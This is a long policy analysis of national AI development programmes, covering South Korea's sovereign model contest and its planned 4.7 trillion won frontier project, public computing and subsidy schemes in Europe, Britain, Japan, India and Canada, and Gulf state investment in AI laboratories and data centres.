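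The ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud, although its score was high enough to go through. Naver had used vision and audio encoders from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. An encoder is a separate neural network that turns pictures or sound into a form the main language model can process. Qwen's licence allowed Naver to use the encoders, but the ministry ruled that a team may borrow a foreign design only if it resets the weights and trains every component itself.

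Naver replied that it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry made clear what teams could borrow only after they had submitted their models. Naver accepted the decision and did not try to return.

The principle behind the ruling is reasonable, since a team that relies on Alibaba's encoders may need Alibaba again when it wants better ones. But an encoder is much easier to replace than a language model, and the ministry could have given Naver a deadline for replacing the encoders. Instead, it lost a company that had been training large language models since before ChatGPT.

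With two teams gone, the ministry was one team short, so it held an extra competition for the free place. The winner was Motif Technologies, a start-up that had split off from the software company Moreh in February 2025.

### The second round

The four teams published their new models in July 2026, and the ministry announced the results on 18 August. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. Motif was eliminated, although its model, Motif 3, had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten points ahead of Upstage's. Kan and colleagues report that Motif also ranked first in the contest's benchmark part but was ranked last by both experts and users.

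Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* gives the averages and spreads for each part, which help explain how this could happen.

| Part | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Benchmarks had the largest of the three official weights (40, 35 and 25), but user scores differed more between teams and so had more influence on the result. Motif led every rival on benchmarks, by at most 4 points, but trailed the best team by 5 points on user scores and 2.4 on expert scores.

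Kan and colleagues call Motif's last place "baffling". Users knew which company had made each model, which may have helped the famous ones. The experts scored teams on "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", where a large group such as LG or SK has an advantage over a start-up. Kan and colleagues also heard that some experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, which is an odd objection because the contest requires every team to publish its technology.

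The ministry's position is also defensible, because a team can tune a model to do well on benchmarks and the project was meant to produce AI that Koreans would use. For this round the ministry had added a panel of 200 members of the public, of whom 185 responded, so the low user score was not just the opinion of a few specialists. But without a blind test nobody can tell how much of that score was due to the model and how much to the company's name. In September the ministry rejected Motif's appeal and said it would give detailed reasons later, according to ZDNet Korea.

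### What Motif 3 cost

Motif has fewer than 30 staff and has raised $17 million. It had access to 768 Nvidia B200 chips, which together draw less than 2 megawatts. The first model it trained from scratch, in June 2025, had 2.6 billion parameters. Motif 3 is much larger, but still less than half the size of the models from LG and SK Telecom. On the Artificial Analysis index, it also beat the best American open-weight models of the time, from Nvidia and the well-funded start-up Thinking Machines.

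SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, estimates that the computing for Motif 3 cost about $15 million at September's prices. This includes experiments as well as the final training run, but not salaries or data. For comparison, the ministry is spending about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent 1,000 B200s for each team in the third round.

Kan and colleagues conclude that any major country could afford to train a good model from scratch. Motif 3 supports that conclusion if the benchmarks are roughly right. It is a much poorer guide to the cost of reaching the frontier, because each further improvement may cost far more than the last.

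### The 57-point threshold

Motif 3 scored 47 on the index in August. Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 63, its Fable 5 scored 62 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 scored 61. The ministry said a Korean model would have needed more than 57 points to meet the 95 per cent target.

The threshold of 57 looks slightly too low. It is exactly 95 per cent of 60, but all three American models scored above 60. The ministry may have taken 95 per cent of GPT 5.6's score of 61, which is 57.95, and dropped the decimals. Based on the best American score, the threshold should have been about 60. The difference hardly affects the verdict, because Motif 3 had reached about 75 per cent of that score and the other Korean models were further behind.

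### Why the ministry changed course

Before the second round ended, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had begun to argue that South Korea should go beyond the contest and develop frontier models. The Asia Business Daily's *One Year of Laying the Groundwork* reports that he said at a press conference on 29 May that once someone achieves AGI "the speed gap will grow exponentially", and that to reach AGI "we must step into the frontier model arena".

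This is the self-improvement view of AGI, but Bae has other reasons. He has warned that South Korea could become subordinate to other countries without its own frontier model, a warning that became more persuasive when access to an American model was interrupted this summer.

His deputy, Ryu Je-myung, dates the change to April, when Anthropic presented its Mythos model. The ministry spent the next two months consulting companies and experts, who agreed that competition had moved to a different level and that the contest was too small to keep up. In August Bae said the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

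The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon disputes this account. He pointed out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). "What was lacking was our strategy," he wrote. His criticism is reasonable, because officials should have expected rapid progress when the target moves with the world's best models.

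### The 4.7 trillion won project

The new project is due to start in March 2027. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), of which about 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion for training data. Participating companies must raise matching private money. The government would buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the public can share in any profits, as Nam explains in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

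The chip budget is about $285,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networks and other costs. Seo (2026), in an iNews24 article on the ministry's budget proposal, gives the exact figure as 3.85 trillion won and says the data budget should buy about 1 trillion high-quality tokens (pieces of text).

Officials have described the goal in different ways. In his November budget speech, President Lee Jae-myung promised a model with the "highest performance" in the world, according to East Money (2026). A month earlier, Ryu had told reporters that aiming for parity with American companies and their vast capital was unrealistic, but that about 5 trillion won of public money, matched by investors, might produce a model close to China's best open-weight ones. He also called the 95 per cent standard vague and said the ministry was working out a more specific target with experts.

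Ryu's goal is more believable, because $3.5 billion is about a twentieth of what Anthropic has committed to pay in one year. But it fits poorly with Bae's argument from AGI. If the leader's advantage grows exponentially, a country that matches China's open models will still fall behind, though from a better starting position. The project is easier to defend as insurance against losing access to foreign models.

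Bae told the National Assembly in October that he had proposed the project himself. His ministry first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. But the new project would provide more than 10,000 chips, compared with the roughly 1,000 each finalist was due to get, so officials feared accusations of favouritism and decided to invite applications from everyone. Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party asked for records of who had made these decisions. Bae replied that the ministry had not kept minutes of every discussion, according to Seo's report on the hearing of 23 October.

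### The December vote

The money comes from the new Future Fund, which will invest extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. The People Power Party wanted to scrap the fund and use the revenue to repay government debt. On 2 December the two main parties reached a compromise, and the Assembly passed the 2027 budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, as Park Yun-ho (2026) reports in the Electronic Times.

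The compromise cut the fund's project spending for next year from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. Much of the cut came from moving eleven programmes, such as child allowances, to other budgets, according to Edaily's article on the fund (2026). The government may now change up to 20 per cent of the fund's spending without the Assembly's approval, instead of the 30 per cent it wanted (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*).

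The vote left the frontier project almost unchanged. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in ZDNet Korea that the science ministry kept its whole AI budget of 9.4 trillion won, including 4.6 trillion for the chips, data and talent needed for a top model.

### Which figure refers to what

Reports on South Korea's programme use many different sums, and some readers may take the larger ones for the cost of the contest.

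| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 120 billion won | Chip rental for three teams in the contest's third round |
| About $350 million (470 billion won) | Total public budget for the contest |
| 4.6 or 4.7 trillion won | Public money for the frontier project |
| 5.6 trillion won | All the ministry's 2027 spending on top models and related technology |
| 9.4 trillion won | The ministry's whole AI budget for 2027 |
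| 16 trillion won | The frontier project with private money included |

The $350 million figure comes from SemiAnalysis and includes the 120 billion won. The two figures for the frontier project seem to differ because of rounding. Seo's article lists 3.85 trillion won for chips, 0.8 trillion for data and 0.025 trillion for talent, a total of 4.675 trillion. One official might round this up and another round it down.

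The 16 trillion won figure is the least certain. Park used it in the October hearing, and it includes an assumed 11 trillion won of private investment, more than twice the public share, while Ryu has spoken only of private money that corresponds to the government's.

Reports also disagree about how many chips each finalist will have in 2027. In a July Edaily article, Kim and Han (2026) give 2,000 per team, but Bae and Ryu have since said about 1,000. The higher number may be the total for both teams.

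### Contest or concentration

The contest gave the ministry information it could not have got from applications. An official choosing one national champion in August 2025 would probably have picked Naver or LG, and would have had no reason to pick Motif. The contest also left the country with several open models and, according to an industry official Nam quotes, a larger pool of skilled people.

The contest was slow and spread resources thinly. The ministry will have taken about eighteen months to get from five teams to two, while the gap to the frontier widened. A thousand chips in each of three places cannot do the same training run as 3,000 in one. Sharing the data avoided some duplication, but every team still had to pay for its own experiments. Ryu has also admitted that elimination left a stigma on companies. That stigma hurts a start-up looking for customers. Kan and colleagues think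 Motif may have to leave South Korea to find capital and chips.

Such rules also affect what teams work on. Upstage earned high marks partly for its links with the web portal Daum and its use of Korean chips. Both may help adoption, but working on partnerships leaves a team less time to improve its model.

Concentrating resources solves the problem of scale, because one team with 10,000 newer chips can attempt a model that none of the contestants could train. But the ministry will have no second Korean team of the same size for comparison, so if it chooses badly, it may find out only after spending most of the money. The stakes also make failure hard to admit. Bae has told the Assembly that failure could have serious consequences for the whole economy.

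Matching money creates its own bias, in favour of large companies. The project is open to start-ups and to companies that never entered the contest, so Motif can apply. But Motif has raised a total of only about 0.5% of what the government plans to invest. It could realistically take part only as a junior partner of a large company, and the same would be true of almost any small team, even an unusually good one. Smaller firms have a similar worry about the AI budget as a whole. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to reserve some of its chips for them and for university laboratories.

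Specialists disagree about whether to keep both programmes. In Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that companies and public bodies will choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the contest. Bae replies that industry does not always need a huge model, and that cost, speed and security matter too. The ministry has already found one use for smaller domestic models, a free chatbot service for the whole population, which has a budget of 250 billion won next year.

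Holding a short contest and then concentrating resources is probably better than doing either alone, because the ministry can compare teams cheaply before it makes a large investment. The first stage cost about a tenth of what the government plans to invest in the second. This approach works only if the ministry judges the teams well and uses what it learns. Blind user tests and clear rules on borrowed components would have improved the judging at very little cost.

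The timetable makes the second condition harder to meet. The ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier project as soon as the budget passed, but it will not choose the contest's two finalists until mid-February. It wants to use the final results when it selects the frontier team, possibly in the same month, but has not decided how much weight to give them. Applicants therefore have to find partners and investors before they know who has won the contest or how much a win will count in the selection.

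## Public computing and subsidies for home developers in Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan and India

Most governments outside the United States and China pay for computers, give grants or buy shares, and leave domestic universities and companies to build the models. They spread their money more widely than South Korea, which plans to concentrate its funding on one large model.

A public computer is useful whichever developer succeeds, but its chips go out of date within a few years. A grant can pay for work that investors would not fund, though the state usually gets no money back if it succeeds. Shares give taxpayers part of any profit, but they give officials a financial interest in a company they may have to regulate. With all three kinds of support, the developer chooses the design, so a country can have a national AI programme even if nobody in its government could train a model.

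### The European Union's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) aims to make the EU "a leading AI continent". Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*, which describes an advance copy of the plan, reports that the largest computing sites should support frontier models, including those approaching AGI. The EU therefore wants its computers to be ready for AGI, but has not asked anyone to build AGI. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), the EU's main policy for using AI, puts about €1 billion into adoption because only 13.5 per cent of EU businesses used AI.

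The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, runs the computing programme. It oversees 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and companies computing time and advice. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* web page gives their budget as €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

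The next step is a group of up to seven much larger "gigafactories". EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Most the EU might add later, per site | €400 million | €800 million |

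The EU and member states provide this money by promising to buy computing time for five years after a site opens, rather than by giving the builders a grant. The builders can show this promise to banks and investors. The EU's purchases may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. If both paid the maximum, they would cover 34 per cent of the equipment cost. The builders would pay the rest, as well as the cost of the buildings and running costs.

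EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at roughly €30 billion, of which €10 billion would be public. According to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026), the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion of the public money, and member states are expected to match it. The other €8 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not agreed.

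In the first contracts, half of the public buyers' computing time at medium sites and 40 per cent at large ones will go to ready-made services, such as hosted models for public offices and small firms. If a European developer needs many chips at once for a very large training run, the operator need only make its best efforts to free them. The purchases may therefore support the adoption of AI as much as the development of frontier models.

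The sites will also be only partly sovereign. A company under European control must lead each project, and core data must stay in the EU. But the chips will be American, as Stan notes, and large foreign cloud companies may rent capacity as "anchor customers". The data-location rules do not cover the services these companies sell. This exception makes commercial sense, because a new site needs a few large customers to cover its costs, but a gigafactory that rented most of its chips to an American cloud company would do little for European independence.

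Progress has been slow: EuroHPC JU planned to invite bids in February 2026 but did so on 30 July. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states had signed the joint purchase agreement. The first deadline for bids, 12 November, also slipped. Bids for the large sites closed on 3 December, while bidders for the medium ones have until 4 February 2027, so that governments can finish their budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The winners then have up to 18 months to open, so the first sites may not be running until the second half of 2028. At their full minimum size, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, less than an eighth of what Epoch AI projects for the Stargate site in New Mexico.

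### Contests for a European model

The Commission also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring companies and universities together. It was to start in early 2026 and speed up European work on highly capable general-purpose models, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025). In February the Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest for a single project. The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

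The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. It will build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) promises performance "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". This makes EUROPA the clearest case of EU support for a near-frontier model, though the prize looks small for such a promise. The minimum size is also a poor test of quality, since in South Korea's contest Motif's model beat rivals more than twice its size on the benchmarks.

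Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is taking a different route with a €125 million contest for laboratories that want to skip the current race in language models and find the next approach. *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (SPRIND, 2025) set out a plan to fund ten teams for 24 months from July 2026 and choose up to three winners in autumn 2028. Each winner should then be ready to raise €1 billion.

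If the teams shared the money equally, each would get €12.5 million, enough for experiments but not for a frontier model. That suits a search for new ideas, because a good idea can show promise at small scale. Raising the €1 billion afterwards is harder, since SPRIND cannot make anyone invest it. A successful team's best offer may come from an American company.

### Mistral and Apertus

Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, grew mostly outside these programmes. Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, supplied €1.3 billion of this, and the French state investment bank Bpifrance also took part. That December Mistral released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters.

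Mistral markets itself on independence from American suppliers rather than on AGI, and its customers include public bodies such as the French armed forces ministry. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in 2024 that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God", and that he believed in neither God nor AGI. As a European champion, a private company can hire and raise money without waiting for 27 governments to agree, but its owners can change its plans or sell it, and several of Mistral's investors are American.

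Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has taken a wholly public approach. The federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The wider Swiss AI Initiative had 20 million francs from the federal universities' budget and more than 10 million hours of chip time. Its goal is trustworthy AI for research and society rather than AGI.

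Apertus is more open than an ordinary open-weight model. Its developers published the weights, the training code, the methods and the means to rebuild the training data, so another team can check what went into the model or repeat the work with changes. They left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even when they had older copies of the pages. The project comes close to full sovereign AI, apart from the foreign chips. But leaving out data and publishing every improvement make it harder to beat companies that do neither.

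### The proposal for a "CERN for AI"

Some Europeans want a joint AI laboratory instead of many separate grants. Their model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve countries founded in 1954 because none could afford the machines alone. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has argued for a similar centre since 2018. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed plan for one that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI, at an estimated cost of roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years.

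That is about as much as the seven gigafactories, but most of it would have to be public money. In return, governments would get a team of researchers with a common goal as well as computers. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also called the gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI", but the comparison is loose, because CERN chooses experiments and employs the people who run the machines, while a gigafactory rents computing time to whoever qualifies. RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science, is closer to a shared research body, but it began with only €107 million.

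Critics doubt that a joint laboratory could move fast enough, because a frontier model can be out of date within months. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it started up in 2008. Governments that fund a shared project also tend to want part of it at home, so the laboratory's chips and staff could end up divided among several countries. Recruitment would also be harder than at CERN, because physicists who want to work on the largest collider have to go there, while AI researchers can earn far more at OpenAI.

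Supporters reply that countries could fund the laboratory jointly, as they do CERN, without copying all of CERN's rules. A few countries could start without the others, put most of the chips in one place and give the director authority over research and hiring. They could also pay outside normal public salary scales, and some researchers would accept less than an American salary to work in Europe on a public mission.

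This is a good answer on salaries and on speed once the laboratory exists, but it is less convincing on how governments would get the laboratory built. They have already had to delay the gigafactory bids to settle their budgets, even though that project needs much less money from them and should have sites in at least seven countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). With a single laboratory, most of the benefits would go to one country, and the others would still have to pay.

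### Britain

Britain's government says it aims for resilience and growth. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," AI minister Kanishka Narayan says in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not include a goal of building AGI.

Britain supports AI companies mainly through the Sovereign AI Fund, which buys shares in British AI firms. The fund grew out of a government unit that received up to £500 million in 2025. In November it invested in Agon, a London start-up that builds a "virtual battlefield" for testing military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). The fund and a second state investor contributed to a $70 million round that valued Agon at $450 million. Agon is not trying to build a general model, though its work could be valuable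 to the armed forces.

Researchers can also use public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Those chips are enough to train a respectable open model, but the smallest European gigafactory must open with several times as much computing power.

The October 2026 Budget shows more clearly what the government values. The Treasury's advance announcement included these sums:

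| Purpose | New money |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a £100 million AI laboratory | £165 million |
| AI-based cyber defence | £130 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million |

The Cabinet Office later put the addition to the fund at £140 million. Chancellor John Healey may have increased it before Budget day, because the reported total for the package also rose, from over £600 million in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) to over £700 million two days later in *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). Even at £140 million, the addition is about a third of the £415 million for the three security items.

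Britain therefore seems to be seeking influence more than a frontier model of its own. The AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This lets British officials study systems that the country could not afford to build, and gives foreign governments a reason to listen to them. Britain also benefits from having Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, because people who leave the company can advise the government or start companies nearby.

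This influence depends on the laboratories' cooperation. The new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is paying towards it. Britain could lose much of what it has gained if an American company stopped sharing its models, or if the American government told it to stop. Some domestic ability to build models would reduce this risk, but the fund is too small to provide it at the frontier.

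### Japan

Japan's AI promotion law, which parliament passed in May 2025, treats AI as a basis for economic development and does not mention AGI. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

Japan's economy ministry started with modest subsidies. Its GENIAC programme, which began in February 2024, pays part of developers' computing bills and helps them find companies with useful data. One result was PLaMo-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters that the Tokyo firm Preferred Networks trained from scratch on Japanese and English text. Companies and researchers can also rent time on Japan's public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips.

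In late 2025 the ministry moved towards a single large project, as South Korea's did a few months later. According to press reports that December, about 1 trillion yen ($6 billion) of support over five years would help a new company involving SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others build a model of about 1 trillion parameters. The first year's draft budget included 387.3 billion yen for domestic foundation models, data and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines.

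Japan has its best chance of an advantage in robotics. Its manufacturers have decades of records of how machines move, wear out and fail, which foreign laboratories cannot collect from the internet. With a domestic model, the manufacturers could use these records without sending them to a foreign supplier.

Manufacturers also want to keep their records from one another, but a robot model needs examples from many machines and factories, in matching formats. The AI Robot Association, a Japanese industry group with government support, is trying to solve this by collecting shared data for an open robot model. If it fails, Japan could spend most of its money on a large language model that does much the same as foreign ones.

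### India

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The electronics and IT ministry is in charge. The mission's slogan, "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India", covers both development and adoption. The mission has seven parts, ranging from computing to skills and safety, and none is about AGI.

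India's government mostly subsidises the use of chips that private companies own. Data-centre firms compete to supply them, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at an average price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. This helps many users cheaply but, like China's scattered data centres, it is less useful for large training runs.

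In April 2025 the ministry chose Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 H100 chips for six months. The next month Sarvam released a model adapted from one of Mistral's. This disappointed some Indian critics, who had expected a model built from scratch. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models built from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

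BharatGen, a group of universities under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is the public counterpart. The mission awarded it 9.9 billion rupees. In February 2026 BharatGen released Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model for the 22 languages that India's constitution lists.

India has financial as well as cultural reasons to build models for its own languages. A model processes text in small pieces, and a model trained mainly on English often splits an Indian word into many more pieces than an English one. The same question then takes longer to answer and costs more in an Indian language. An Indian model can use a vocabulary that fits Indian scripts, and can learn from speech, which is important for people who do not read easily.

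Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, argued in 2024 that India should leave the giant models to Silicon Valley and build small ones for its own uses. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) makes a mathematical case for small models. It scores an AI system by adding up its capability, trustworthiness, affordability and compliance with national rules, with weights that depend on the country. It assumes that trust falls and costs rise as a model grows, so beyond a certain size the total score falls.

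The result depends on those assumptions, and the paper leaves measuring the weights to later work. A larger model might also earn more trust if it made fewer mistakes. Nilekani's practical argument is stronger, because a service that reads out crop prices or fills in a benefits form does not need a frontier model. But an Indian firm that uses foreign models for harder work could still be harmed if the supplier raises prices or withdraws.

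### Canada

Canada's June 2026 strategy covers the next ten years, according to *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026). It emphasises technological sovereignty and public trust, both of which a country could achieve without AGI.

The best example of support for a Canadian developer dates from December 2024, when the federal government promised Cohere, a Toronto company, up to C$240 million towards computing in a new Canadian data centre. The money came from a C$2 billion programme for sovereign computing. Cohere makes models for businesses and governments that want to keep data on their own machines. Its Command A model, from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and can run on two high-end chips.

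The grant shows how hard it is to keep public money within a national industry. Canada gets a domestic customer for computing on its own soil, and Cohere gets chips it might otherwise have rented abroad, but an American company, CoreWeave, runs the data centre and controls the machines.

### What counts as success

These governments would judge their programmes by different results, and each programme could fail in its own way.

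| Programme | What success would look like | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Busy computing sites and an open near-frontier model in 24 languages | Idle chips, or mostly foreign customers |
| Switzerland | A lawful model that others can check and rebuild | Few people use it or build on it |
| Britain | Early knowledge of new risks, and strong home companies | Laboratories stop sharing models before release |
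| Japan | A large model that improves factories and robots | Manufacturers will not share their data |
| India | Cheap AI services in many languages | People prefer free foreign chatbots |
| Canada | Trusted AI from a lasting Canadian supplier | Cohere leaves or is no longer Canadian-owned |

Only some of these programmes fund models meant to approach the best in the world. EUROPA clearly does, at least in its stated aim, and Japan's trillion-parameter project probably does, but Apertus is not meant to reach that level. India and Canada support model developers but ask them mainly for useful and affordable products. Britain's security spending does not fund such models, though it might affect how safely other countries build AGI.

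Success at one of these aims can also hide a lack of control. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, argues that lists of domestic models and data centres do not show whether a government can judge a system independently and change its mind. A public service that wants to leave its cloud provider may have to rewrite its software, move its data and retrain its staff, even if the data centre is in its own country.

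By this standard, Britain's testing institute is valuable even without a frontier model, because it helps officials judge systems without relying on the supplier's word. Apertus also does well, since outsiders can inspect and rebuild it. The gigafactories could meet the standard or fall short. European software and varied customers would make it easier to change suppliers, but a site that depended on one foreign cloud company for most of its income would struggle to refuse that company's terms.

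## State-owned capital in the Gulf and Russia

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Russia, much of the money for AI developers comes from companies that the state or a ruling family controls, including wealth funds, an oil company and a bank. European governments mostly leave the ownership of AI developers to private investors. A state or ruling family can wait a long time for profits. It can also tell one state company to finance another, so some large deals only move public money from one account to another.

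### The UAE's two tracks

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, buys into foreign AI companies and trains models at home. The investment firm MGX makes most of these investments. Abu Dhabi set it up in 2024 with the sovereign fund Mubadala and the technology group G42, which builds data centres and sells cloud computing, as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairs MGX, as the newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports. He also chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser, so the two companies' commercial decisions are close to state policy.

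Two public institutions do much of the domestic model development. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It trained the model from scratch on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. Falcon 180B was for a time among the best open-weight models. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models, such as the 2025 Falcon-H1 family, whose largest model has 34 billion parameters.

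The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) trains researchers and develops open models. It built its K2 Think reasoning model, released in September 2025, on an Alibaba model. MBZUAI also worked with G42 on Jais, a family of Arabic and English models. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, considers frontier open models "essential".

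### Shares in Western laboratories

MGX has put far more money into other companies' frontier models. In 2026 it invested in three of the five leading Western laboratories, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). It joined xAI's $20 billion round in January, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. These sums are totals from all investors, and MGX's share is much smaller.

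MGX also closed its first fund in July, with $49 billion in commitments. Investors pay this money only when the fund asks for it, so the total doesn't show how much has been spent. Some of the money comes from outside the Emirates, and *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that this was the first time the emirate had relied on outside investors. By November the fund had invested in 14 companies.

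*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese 2026) reports that, at the closing price on 19 November, MGX's stake in Anthropic was worth about $20 billion more than MGX had paid for it. MGX has not sold the shares, so the gain could shrink. MGX also owns data centres in the United States and is planning a campus in France with Mistral and the French state investment bank.

Like other outside investors, MGX has little control over the laboratories. But even without votes, an investor can influence a laboratory that hopes to raise more money from it. In a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025, Amodei acknowledged this danger of soft power. He also accepted that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but argued that the company needed the capital to stay at the frontier.

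Other Gulf states have made similar investments. Qatar's sovereign fund owns shares in Anthropic, and the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX took it over.

### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt first phase and a consortium of G42 and American partners. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

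By 8 December 2026, G42's data-centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus*. This capacity is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was only entering its commissioning phase, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers, so the buildings were probably not serving customers yet.

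The other 4.8 gigawatts may differ greatly from the original plan. In March Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later its armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target and showing how close it is to an air base. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that planners now want smaller sites across the country, some underground and with air defences. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost. The first buildings have gone ahead on the original site, so any change would mainly affect later phases.

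Electricity is a constraint even for an energy exporter like the UAE. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's present demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### The American conditions

The UAE can supply land and power, but the United States decides who gets the chips. American officials worried for years that G42 might pass technology to China, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. According to press reports on the 2025 agreement, about a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies in the UAE.

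The current terms are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect in July.

| Buyer in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed |
| Listed American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
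| MGX | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless Washington approves them |

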